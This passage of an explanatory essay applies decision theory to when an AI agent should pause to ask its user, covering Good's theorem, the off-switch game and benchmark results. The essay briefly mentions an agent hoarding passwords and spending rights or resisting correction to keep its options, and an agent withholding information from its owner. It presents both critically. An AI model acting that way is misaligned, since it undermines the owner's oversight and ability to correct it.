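If the agent is 80% sure, pausing and pressing ahead are equally good when the owner notices about 71% of mistakes. Owners can easily notice a visible mistake, such as a plan that includes discounts they had ruled out. Noticing is much harder when the finished plan leaves out the fact that would have changed the owner's mind. For example, an owner who never hears about the competitor's free returns has no reason to send the discount plan back.

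Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in their agent's calculation. To save computing time, they set the chance of a correction equal to the chance that the agent's top guess is wrong, which in effect assumes that the user always notices a wrong guess. With the sales numbers, their formula gives 9.4. In the tests with corrections, their agent scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections in total. The simulated user in those tests compared each short answer with a written goal before accepting it. A busy owner is unlikely to check a forty-page sales plan as thoroughly, so an agent that makes the same assumption there will press ahead too often.

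### Good's theorem

The owner's answer was worth 2 before subtracting the cost. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that, given certain premises, a free answer can never have negative value. Ramsey had proved this decades earlier in a note published long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

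The proof is short:

1. Let a\* be the best action under the agent's present belief, so that V(b) = EU(a\*).
2. After any reply y, the agent can still choose a\*. It will pick something else only if that looks at least as good, so V(b_y) is at least the expected utility of a\* under b_y.
3. This holds for every reply, so it also holds on average. The expected utility after asking is at least the average, over all replies, of the expected utility of a\*.
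4. By Bayes' rule, p(y) · b_y(g) is the probability that the goal is g and the reply is y. Adding this up over all replies gives b(g), so the agent's possible later beliefs average out to its present one. Expected utility is a weighted sum of these beliefs, so the average in step 3 is simply EU(a\*), which is V(b).

The value of information is therefore never negative. It is positive if at least one possible reply would make another action strictly better than a\*. The theorem holds on average, so a particular reply can still mislead the agent into a worse choice.

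### Testing the premises

Good's theorem depends on these premises:

- Asking is free.
- The agent has the same actions available after asking as before.
- Asking does not change the facts that the agent is uncertain about.
- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- The utility of each action, given the facts, is the same whether or not the agent asked.

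Asking a person always has some downside, but the agent can easily subtract it from the value of pausing. The options may also change during a pause. For example, another company may take the advertising slot while the agent waits for a reply, and the agent should then count the lost slot against pausing.

A language model usually writes a new plan after the reply instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the new plan may be worse by bad luck. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the expected loss from imperfect drafting. Suppose each draft has probability δ of falling more than ε short of the best possible plan, utilities span a range D, and the agent picks the best of K drafts. The expected loss is then at most ε + (D − ε) · δ^K. With D = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, this comes to 3.35 for one draft and about 0.76 for three. The owner's answer is worth 2 before subtracting 1 for the pause, so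 the bound guarantees that pausing helps on average with three drafts but not with one.

Asking can also change the facts. If the agent writes to the competitor to find out whether its low prices are permanent, the competitor learns that someone is watching its prices and may cut them further. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which a reliable predictor has already put less money in the boxes if she expected you to look for information first. Asking users about their own wishes seldom causes this problem, unless the question changes those wishes.

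No real agent follows Bayes' rule perfectly. An owner might reply sarcastically, "Sure, let's race to the bottom", and the agent might take this as support for discounts. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. If an agent thinks there is any chance that it will update wrongly, then in some choices it maximizes expected utility by refusing free information. Neth also notes that an agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. The guarantee can therefore fail, but in most ordinary cases a competent agent can expect to gain from a clear answer to a relevant question.

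### Utilities that change with the answer

The premise that utilities stay fixed matters most when goals depend on intermediate results. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how this premise can fail, using the example of a choice between a crime novel and a biography. You would enjoy the novel more, and you can find out for free who the villain is before choosing. If you do, you spoil the novel and will pick the biography, which leaves you worse off than if you hadn't found out.

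Something similar can happen to the web shop owner. Suppose that if the agent presses ahead with the discount plan, there is a 90% chance that the owner will be happy with it, for an expected utility of 9. If the agent instead pauses to describe the competitor, there is a 30% chance that the owner will set their heart on matching the competitor's year of free returns, which the shop can't afford, and any plan will then be worth only 5 to them. Otherwise they get exactly the plan they want, worth 10. Even if pausing has no other drawback, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, less than the 9 from pressing ahead.

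A natural reply is to treat the future goal as an unknown fact. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the owner might want after seeing the result. Kreps treated people's future tastes in much the same way. In the earlier example, the owner, after learning about the competitor, would want discounts with probability 0.6 and held prices otherwise. Pressing ahead with discounts is worth 6, and showing the result and asking is worth 10 before subtracting the pause cost, so the value of information is 4. Good's theorem then applies, because the utility of each plan depends only on a fact that was there all along, even though the owner's goal seems to change during the task.

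This reply works if the owner would form the same goal whether they learned about the competitor during a pause or from the finished report. It doesn't work for the owner who wants to match the free returns, because that wish arises only if the agent pauses. If the agent lists what the owner would want after a pause and what they would want without one as two unknown facts, then the same discount plan has different utilities depending on whether the agent paused, which the premise rules out.

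A reader's comment below *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* suggests avoiding this by treating reading the novel with and without knowing the villain as two different acts. Each act would then have a fixed utility, but you could no longer read the novel in suspense after learning the answer, so the premise about available options would fail instead.

Good's theorem therefore supports pausing for a triggered preference when the pause only brings forward a wish the owner would form anyway. When the pause affects which wish forms, the agent must estimate the utility of each case separately and can't assume that more information is better. It must also decide whose satisfaction counts, because few owners would appreciate an agent withholding information to make them easier to please.

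### When the user makes the decision

In many pauses, the agent proposes one action and the user approves or rejects it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a simple version of this with a robot and a human. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but is unsure of the utility U of its proposed action. It has three options:

| The robot's choice | If the human would approve | If the human would reject |
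|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human approves the action if U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), since the human cuts off all the negative cases. Without the human's help, the robot can get only max(average of U, 0). The difference is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average under the robot's belief. This has the same structure as the value of information, with the best choice inside the average in one term and outside it in the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel themselves. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

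Neth illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

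Such a small advantage disappears quickly if Alice makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes. The hotel is worth 45 on average when she wants it and −5 when she doesn't, so asking is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

That low threshold assumes that Alice is as likely to turn down a hotel she would love as one she barely likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which the human approves an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes, but they happen mostly when little is at stake. The value of asking depends more on how much is lost through the user's errors than on how often they happen. With β = 5 in the second hotel example, Alice answers wrongly about 6% of the time, yet asking is still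 worth about 40.2.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from asking if it is very uncertain and the human responds well to differences in utility, but loses if it already has strong reasons for its guess and the human often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it's clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

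Neth explains that none of this contradicts Good's theorem, because deferring to someone is different from learning from them. An assistant that learns Alice's answer and remains free to ignore it can never expect to lose by asking. With ε at 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said and get 40. Deferring changes the actions available to the assistant, because it can no longer overrule her.

An agent that pauses for its owner's decision is normally supposed to carry that decision out, so pausing is closer to deferring to the owner. Letting the agent overrule the owner would protect against careless answers, but an agent with badly mistaken beliefs would then dismiss the answers that could correct them. When an answer is surprising and a mistake would be serious, the agent can ask the owner to confirm the answer.

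The human in these examples knows everything they need to judge the proposal. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent can see different things. If the agent sees only a noisier version of what the human sees, it can always defer. In other cases, giving the human more information can lead the agent to defer less often. The sales agent has seen the competitor's prices, but the owner has not. If the agent asked only "Do you approve the discount plan?", the owner would have to decide without the relevant facts, and the agent would learn little from a rejection about what the owner would want if they had those facts.

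### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Besides acting or asking, an agent can do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares these three options using LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

Suppose the sales agent has found that a pricing error overcharged some customers. Let p be the probability that the owner wants to send refunds. Again with invented numbers, asking costs 1 and leads to the right decision:

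| Option | Owner wants refunds | Owner doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send refunds | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Ask | 9 | 7 | 7 + 2p |
| Do nothing | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6p |

If the agent could not ask, it would compare 10p with 8 − 6p and send the refunds if p was above 0.5. If it can ask, asking is as good as doing nothing when 7 + 2p = 8 − 6p, which gives p = 0.125, and as good as sending the refunds when 7 + 2p = 10p, which gives p = 0.875. The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.875, and send the refunds above 0.875.

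If the owner is in a meeting and a question carries a penalty of 2, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.75. At a penalty of 4 the range vanishes, and the agent is back to a single threshold of 0.5. Horvitz describes other circumstances that can move the thresholds. A user who is concentrating on something else suffers more from an unwanted action, so the program should be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act at a lower probability. LookOut let users state their utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

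The thresholds are practical because the program has to estimate only one probability while running. They suit a single action that the user either wants or doesn't. An agent that has to distinguish several goals and choose among several questions needs to work out the value of each question.

### Letting a language model do the calculation

Dong and colleagues turned the general calculation into a procedure for language models. It goes through these steps:

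1. The model lists the possible goals of the user and gives each one a probability.
2. The program calculates V(b), the expected utility of the best action under those probabilities.
3. The model proposes a few questions that have a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each goal would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the goals gives the probability of each answer.
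5. For each possible answer, the model estimates the probabilities of the goals again, as if the user had just given it. The program then calculates V(b_y).
6. The program averages these values over the answers and subtracts V(b) and the cost of the question.
7. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it, updates its beliefs on the real answer and starts again. Otherwise, or when it has used up its allowance of questions, it acts.

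The researchers tried it on four tasks. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100 by asking yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. In another, it had to diagnose a patient with one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the flight recommendation task, it saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the online shopping task, it had to buy a product after the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request.

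The comparison included agents that never asked questions, agents that asked a fixed number, agents told to ask when unsure, and agents that asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. The table shows GPT-4.1's results after deducting a penalty for each question, 0.01 for the first number in each cell and 0.05 for the second. For fixed numbers and confidence thresholds, it shows the best result from several settings. The first task column combines animals and diagnosis, and its figures are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20.

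| Method | Animals and diagnosis | Flights | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Ask when unsure | 10.26 / 2.89 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| Fixed number | 14.40 / 8.30 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| Confidence threshold | 11.49 / 7.84 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.53 |
| Value of information | 14.14 / 9.07 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.52 |

The value-of-information agent scores at or near the top in every column without tuning for each task. Asking a fixed 20 questions per animal game did slightly better on the combined task at the lower cost, and never asking did best in the online shop at the higher cost.

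Two examples show how the value-of-information agent took the stakes into account. In an animal-guessing game where the answer was an alpaca, it stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, although it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have continued to the seventeenth question. In a medical case, the threshold agent reached 90% after nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth.

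Dong and colleagues report that their agent beat the best alternative by up to 1.36 points. That lead came from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined task with a penalty of 0.05 per question, where their agent scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. Another of their tables gives 4.05 and 3.79 for what appears to be the same comparison, a lead of only 0.26. At a penalty of 0.10, their agent trailed the best alternative by 0.90, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. They say the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but in their printed results it fell short in at least five, three of them by small margins.

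The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. If its probabilities are accurate, an agent that asks only when a question's value exceeds the penalty for asking should do no worse on average than one that acts at once. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Errors in these probabilities do little harm when the penalty is small, but when it is large, the agent loses heavily on questions that were not worth asking.

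Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide separate evidence for the approach. In their household cooking test, their agent satisfied about 50% of the user's preferences with no examples of other users to learn from. An agent that always asked did about as well but needed eleven times as many questions. With examples, their agent reached 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask. They also found that letting language models reason for longer did not make them ask better questions. Beyond a low level of effort, the models asked very few clarifying questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning on their answers.

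### What the calculation leaves out

In Dong and colleagues' procedure, the agent asks all its questions before taking a final action, which ends the conversation. The sales agent could start the procedure after finding the competitor, but the procedure doesn't let it compare asking now with writing the market analysis first and asking later.

The procedure also assumes that the user's goal is fixed and is on the model's list. If free returns aren't on the list, no simulated owner will ask for them, so the calculation assigns no value to the chance that a pause might bring them up. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because a goal that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 after any answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model add new goals to the list after each message from the user. This helps the agent recover from a surprising reply, but the agent still doesn't account for such replies when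 it decides whether to ask.

Finally, both methods look only one question ahead, which can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose the owner has decided on an advertising campaign, and the agent has to choose whether to start it in October or April. The campaign will feature either coats or swimwear, and it will run in either Europe or Australia. October is right for coats in Europe and for swimwear in Australia, and April is right for the other two combinations. All four combinations are equally likely. The right month is worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

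Without asking, the agent has an expected utility of 5. If it asks only about the product and hears "coats", Europe and Australia are still equally likely, so its expected utility is still 5. The same is true if it asks only about the country, so each question alone has a value of 0. With both answers, the agent knows the right month and its utility rises to 10, so the two questions together have a value of 5. If each question reduces utility by 1, asking both leaves 8. An agent that looks only one question ahead calculates a net value of −1 for each, so it asks neither and its expected utility stays at 5.

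The agent could avoid this by putting both questions in one message. It would then consider four possible replies, each of which settles the month, and the calculation would work. But the model has to generate the combined message first, and the number of replies to simulate doubles with every yes-or-no question it adds. If the second question arises only from later work, the agent can't combine them.

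Looking one question ahead can also make an agent ask too soon. In the earlier choice between responses A and B, pausing is worth 9 and committing to A is worth 8. Suppose the agent is about to read the owner's old emails anyway, and there is a 50% chance that they will settle the choice. Reading them first and asking only if necessary has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, however, the agent would ask now, because the rule compares asking only with committing at once. *Proactive Service Agents* uses a better comparison, between asking now and continuing to the next decision with the option to ask later.

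## Where in the task to pause

An agent can put off a question with little harm as long as the user's choices stay open. Economists studied this problem in land development in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Claude Henry analysed similar decisions in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. An owner can build on wild land later, but can't restore it after building. Both papers concluded that a planner who looks only at average costs and benefits will make irreversible choices too often. Waiting has an extra benefit, known as *option value*, because the planner can still act on whatever they learn in the meantime.

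Suppose the web shop agent can book a non-refundable advertising slot on the first morning, before it knows why sales fell. In two days, its price comparison will reveal the cause, but the slot will then cost 1 more. With invented numbers, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Competitor (probability 0.6) | Pricing error (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book now | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the cause, then decide | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
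| Wait, learn nothing, then book | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Never book | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than booking now, even at the higher price, but an agent that compares only booking now with never booking will book. The option value is 5.4 − 3 = 2.4, the amount that learning the cause adds to the value of waiting. An agent that has already booked gains nothing from learning the cause, because it can no longer act on that information.

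The agent should book now rather than wait if there is more than about a 26% chance that another company will take the slot in the meantime. The example assumes that the news arrives whatever the agent does, but sometimes the agent has to act to learn anything, for instance by offering a discount to a few customers for a week. A small trial like this can be worth starting early because it provides information and leaves most of the choice open.

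The best place to pause is therefore usually after the informative result and before the first step that would be hard to undo or would waste a lot of work if the plan changed. In the sales task, that point comes after the agent finds the competitor and before it signs a contract, emails the customers or writes forty pages about discounts. If the deadline for that step falls before the result, the agent can try to get the result sooner or look for a slot it can cancel. If neither works, it has to ask the owner whether to take the risk.

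### Work that every likely goal needs

The agent can often do useful work between the result and the time-consuming step. Suppose the sales plan needs four hours of market analysis whichever response the owner prefers, and six hours of writing that depends on whether the owner chooses discounts or advertising. *Commitment* is the share of the work done so far that would be lost if the agent guessed wrong about an unsettled matter. After four hours, an agent that started with the analysis has a commitment of 0%, while one that started by writing the discount plan has a commitment of 100%.

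In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give a mathematical version of this advice. Their agent doesn't know its goal until a human reveals it. They prove that the value of the agent's behaviour before then has two parts: the reward it can expect to collect in that time, and its ability to achieve whichever goal the human reveals. They compare this to a driver without a passenger, who is better off waiting near many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

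If the human reveals the goal with the same probability p at every step, the agent can plan as if each state s of the task earned

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*(s)].

Here E is the average over the possible goals, R(s) is the reward for being in state s under a given goal, and V\*(s) is the most the agent can achieve from s once it knows the goal. The agent also discounts later steps more heavily when p is larger. This turns the problem from a POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process, which is far easier to solve. A higher p shifts weight from immediate reward to flexibility, so an agent that expects an answer soon should be more careful to keep its options open. When all states have the same average reward, only flexibility matters. The sales plan comes close to this case while the agent is preparing it, since the owner gains nothing until delivery.

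In this model the agent can't ask for the goal or influence when the human reveals it, so the result covers what to do before an answer arrives but not when to ask for one. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent could protect its own ability to act by preventing people from correcting it. A sales agent that collected passwords and spending rights "just in case" would be giving itself options the owner never asked for.

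*Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, a master's thesis at MIT, studied very small games in which a robot helps a human whose goal moves around. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, but it rarely took any when the human acted optimally. This may be because keeping options open is worth less if the human will choose badly among them, much as deferring to Alice about the hotel was worth less when she made mistakes.

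### Asking about every cause in advance

The agent could avoid a later pause by asking on the first morning what the owner would want if the cause turned out to be a pricing error, a new competitor or faulty data. The earlier scoring gives 10 for the right response and 0 for an irreversible wrong one, and subtracts 1 for a pause, so pausing after finding the cause is worth 9.

Suppose each advance question subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result, half as much as a pause does, and the owner correctly predicts what they will want 90% of the time. Asking about all three causes in advance is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.5, so pausing later is better. If each question subtracts only 0.3 and the predictions are always right, asking in advance is worth 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1, slightly more than pausing.

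The reliability of the forecasts matters more here than the loss from asking questions. At 90% reliability, wrong forecasts lose 1 on average, the same as a pause, so even if asking questions lost nothing, it would only match the 9 from pausing. If each question loses 0.3, the owner would have to be right 99% of the time for the two approaches to be equally good.

The agent can also ask about some causes and not others. An advance answer helps only if the cause in question turns up. Let p be the probability of that cause, k the cost of the question, c the pause cost, q the reliability of the forecast and U the utility of the right response. If the agent would otherwise have to pause, asking in advance is worthwhile when

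k < p · [c − (1 − q) · U].

Suppose the competitor has probability 0.6, the pricing error 0.3 and faulty data 0.1. If forecasts are perfect and each question subtracts 0.3, asking about the competitor raises the expected value, asking about the pricing error leaves it unchanged, and asking about faulty data lowers it. Asking only about the competitor, and pausing if the cause is something else, gives 10 − 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.3, which is better than asking all three questions or none.

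The owner may find it hardest to say in advance what they would want if the agent found a competitor. Almost anyone can say that they would want faulty data repaired, but the right response to a competitor depends on who it is and what it offers. If the owner answers "I'd have to see", the agent can still plan to pause when it finds one.

### One policy that both acts and asks

An agent that asks all its questions before starting work resembles what Rohin Shah and colleagues call *reward learning*. Their paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares this with *assistance*, in which a single policy decides both what to do and what to ask. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, a reward-learning system has one part that works out what the person wants and a separate part that acts on the result but can't ask anything more.

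Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust. It can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A reward-learning robot can't make this plan, because the question comes in the middle of the work. It would have to guess the filling or do nothing until Alice came home.

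In principle, the single policy can't do worse, because an assistance agent could still ask all its questions first if it found that best. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to a form of assistance with two fixed phases, communication and then action.

The single policy also helps the agent avoid pointless questions. On the podcast, Shah describes a household robot that asks its owner when they like to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens landed from Mars. The last question will almost certainly never matter, so a robot that plans its actions and questions together can put off asking it until the answer becomes relevant. Similarly, the sales agent can wait to ask about refunds until it finds customers who overpaid. The third advantage is that the robot can learn by watching. If Alice starts gathering ingredients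 for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking.

Alice presumably knows which pie she likes before the robot starts. The robot postpones its question because she is away and the answer doesn't matter yet. With the web shop owner, the agent has another reason to wait, because the owner may have no answer until they hear about the competitor.

As Shah says, the paper describes agents that act optimally but does not explain how to build them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues show how hard this can be in a repeated game where the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give algorithms that approach about 63% of the utility of the best joint policies, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

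Less exact methods can still be useful. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a game based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing little about the design, but it needs specific information to help with the final decorations. With its help, a simulated builder took 158 actions instead of 200, and the completed share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. The assistant could not ask questions, but it learned from watching the builder. If the builder removed one block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

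### Asking while the work continues

Users often reply late, and the agent doesn't have to stop as soon as it sends a question. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), study a robot whose human operator is busy with other things and answers after an unpredictable delay. The robot has to choose a question and also a *transient policy*, a plan for what to do until the reply arrives. The value of a question combined with such a plan has three parts:

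1. the cost of the question, which counts against it;
2. the reward the robot expects to collect while it waits;
3. the value it expects from then on, given where it will be when the reply arrives and what it may learn.

How useful a question is depends on when the answer will arrive and what the agent does while it waits. Suppose the owner of the web shop usually replies after three hours. A question about the wording of an email that the agent will send in one hour is useless, because the answer will come too late. A question about discounts is useful if the agent spends those three hours on the market analysis, but less useful if it spends them sending out discount codes.

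Cohn and colleagues' algorithm takes each possible question, works out the best plan for the time spent waiting for a reply, and picks the best combination of question and plan. It allows one open question at a time and repeats the whole calculation when a reply comes in. Like the methods that look only one question ahead, it ignores the possibility of later questions, but it doesn't assume that an answer arrives at once.

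The difference in time can be large. Suppose the agent has three hours of shared analysis and three hours of specific writing left, and the owner replies after five hours:

| While waiting, the agent | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11 hours |
| Does the analysis, then stops | 8 hours |
| Does the analysis, then starts the discount plan | 6.4 hours |

The last figure is based on a 0.8 probability that the owner wants discounts. If the owner does, the agent has one hour of writing left when the reply comes. If not, the agent discards two hours of drafting and needs three more hours, so it finishes no later than if it had stopped. Working on a guess is a good use of waiting time as long as the work takes few resources and the agent can discard it cleanly. Under the definition used here, the agent pauses only when it has no such work left, just before it would have to send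 the codes or sign the contract.

### Pausing at regular intervals

Sometimes the agent can't tell from its results when to pause. A business owner may change plans because of a conversation with the bank, and the sales records won't show it. If the agent can't tell when such changes happen, it can check in at regular intervals.

Computer engineers have a similar problem with crashes. A program that runs for days can save its state at *checkpoints* so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work. John Young worked out the best interval in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974).

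His reasoning carries over to pauses. Let T be the number of minutes of work between pauses, c the pause cost in minutes, λ the number of goal changes per minute, and w the share of the work done after an unnoticed change that turns out to be useless. A crash destroys the work since the last checkpoint, whereas a change of goal spoils the work from the change until the next pause. Both stretches last half an interval on average. The total loss per minute of work is therefore

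c/T + λ · w · T/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (λw)).

If each pause takes 2 minutes, the goal changes once per 100 minutes and all work after a change is wasted (w = 1), the best interval T is √400 = 20 minutes. The total loss is 0.2 minutes per minute of work. It would be 0.25 with intervals of 10 or 40 minutes, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. Most owners probably change their minds less often. With one change per 1,000 minutes, the best interval grows to about 63 minutes.

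The formula relies on several assumptions:

- Goal changes happen at random and at a constant rate, and two changes seldom fall between the same two pauses.
- Each pause brings any change to light.
- Every pause costs the same amount, measured in the same unit as the agent's wasted work.
- The waste grows steadily with the time since the change.
- The pauses themselves don't change the goal, and the user doesn't interrupt between them.

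Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If each pause has only a 50% chance of revealing a change, the best interval in the first example falls from 20 minutes to about 11.5. If a minute of the user's time is worth four minutes of the agent's, c rises to 8 and the best interval rises to 40 minutes.

The assumptions that goals change at a constant rate and that waste builds up steadily are harder to defend. Goals are more likely to change just after the user learns something important, and the damage jumps when the agent takes a step it can't undo. On a fixed schedule, the agent could pause two minutes before it finds the competitor, then send out the discount codes before the next pause. The schedule therefore works best as a fallback for stretches without important results or irreversible steps. Zhou and colleagues weigh a similar trade-off in their model of when to check an agent for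 mistakes.

### Measuring the value of late answers

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much supplying a missing piece of information helps at different points in a task. They used 84 task variants from which other researchers had removed important information. This was the *goal* (what to deliver), a *constraint* (a rule or threshold), an *input* (where to find the data) or the *context*, and some variants lacked more than one of these.

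The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas covers short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany covers office work in a simulated firm, and SWE-Bench Pro covers repairs to real code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

In Gulati and colleagues' method, *forced injection*, the program inserts a message from the user at a set point, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent can't ask questions. The set points were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the average length of each model's runs with full instructions. The researchers also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with the information missing throughout. They made three attempts per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

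One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, three models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, but the user wanted CSV, a plain table. Models that got the clarification 10% of the way through the task produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

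The next table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task variant attempted by one model, and the number of cases is in brackets.

| Missing information | Full instructions | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
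| Constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Context (5) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
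| Constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Context (12) | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues write that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run. This roughly fits MCP-Atlas, where the gain over never being told the goal drops from 38 percentage points when the information arrives at 10% to 10 points when it arrives at 30%. It doesn't fit SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. In TheAgentCompany, learning the goal partway through didn't help at any point, and even with full instructions only 20% of cases succeeded.

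On MCP-Atlas, information about inputs lost its value about as fast as information about goals. The gain from a message about inputs fell from 13 points at 10% of the way through the task to 3 points at 30%, although according to the abstract such information keeps its value until about halfway. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains from both kinds of information lasted longer.

The table gives little support to a third claim, that any kind of information does more harm than good if it arrives after the middle of the run. Of the 22 scores for information that arrived at 70% or 90%, twelve are higher than the score for never being told, four are equal and six are lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight are higher. The largest drop, from 60% to 40%, is a difference of one case in five.

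The SWE-Bench Pro results make late information look more useful than it is. In some tasks, a fully informed model needed only one action on average, so all five messages, including the one labelled 90%, arrived after the first action. There are also so few cases that chance could move a score by about 10 points, which probably explains why some agents did better with a late message than with full instructions. In Gulati and colleagues' significance tests, supplying the missing information was better than never supplying it only when the information concerned goals or constraints, was critical to success, and arrived no later than the 30% point.

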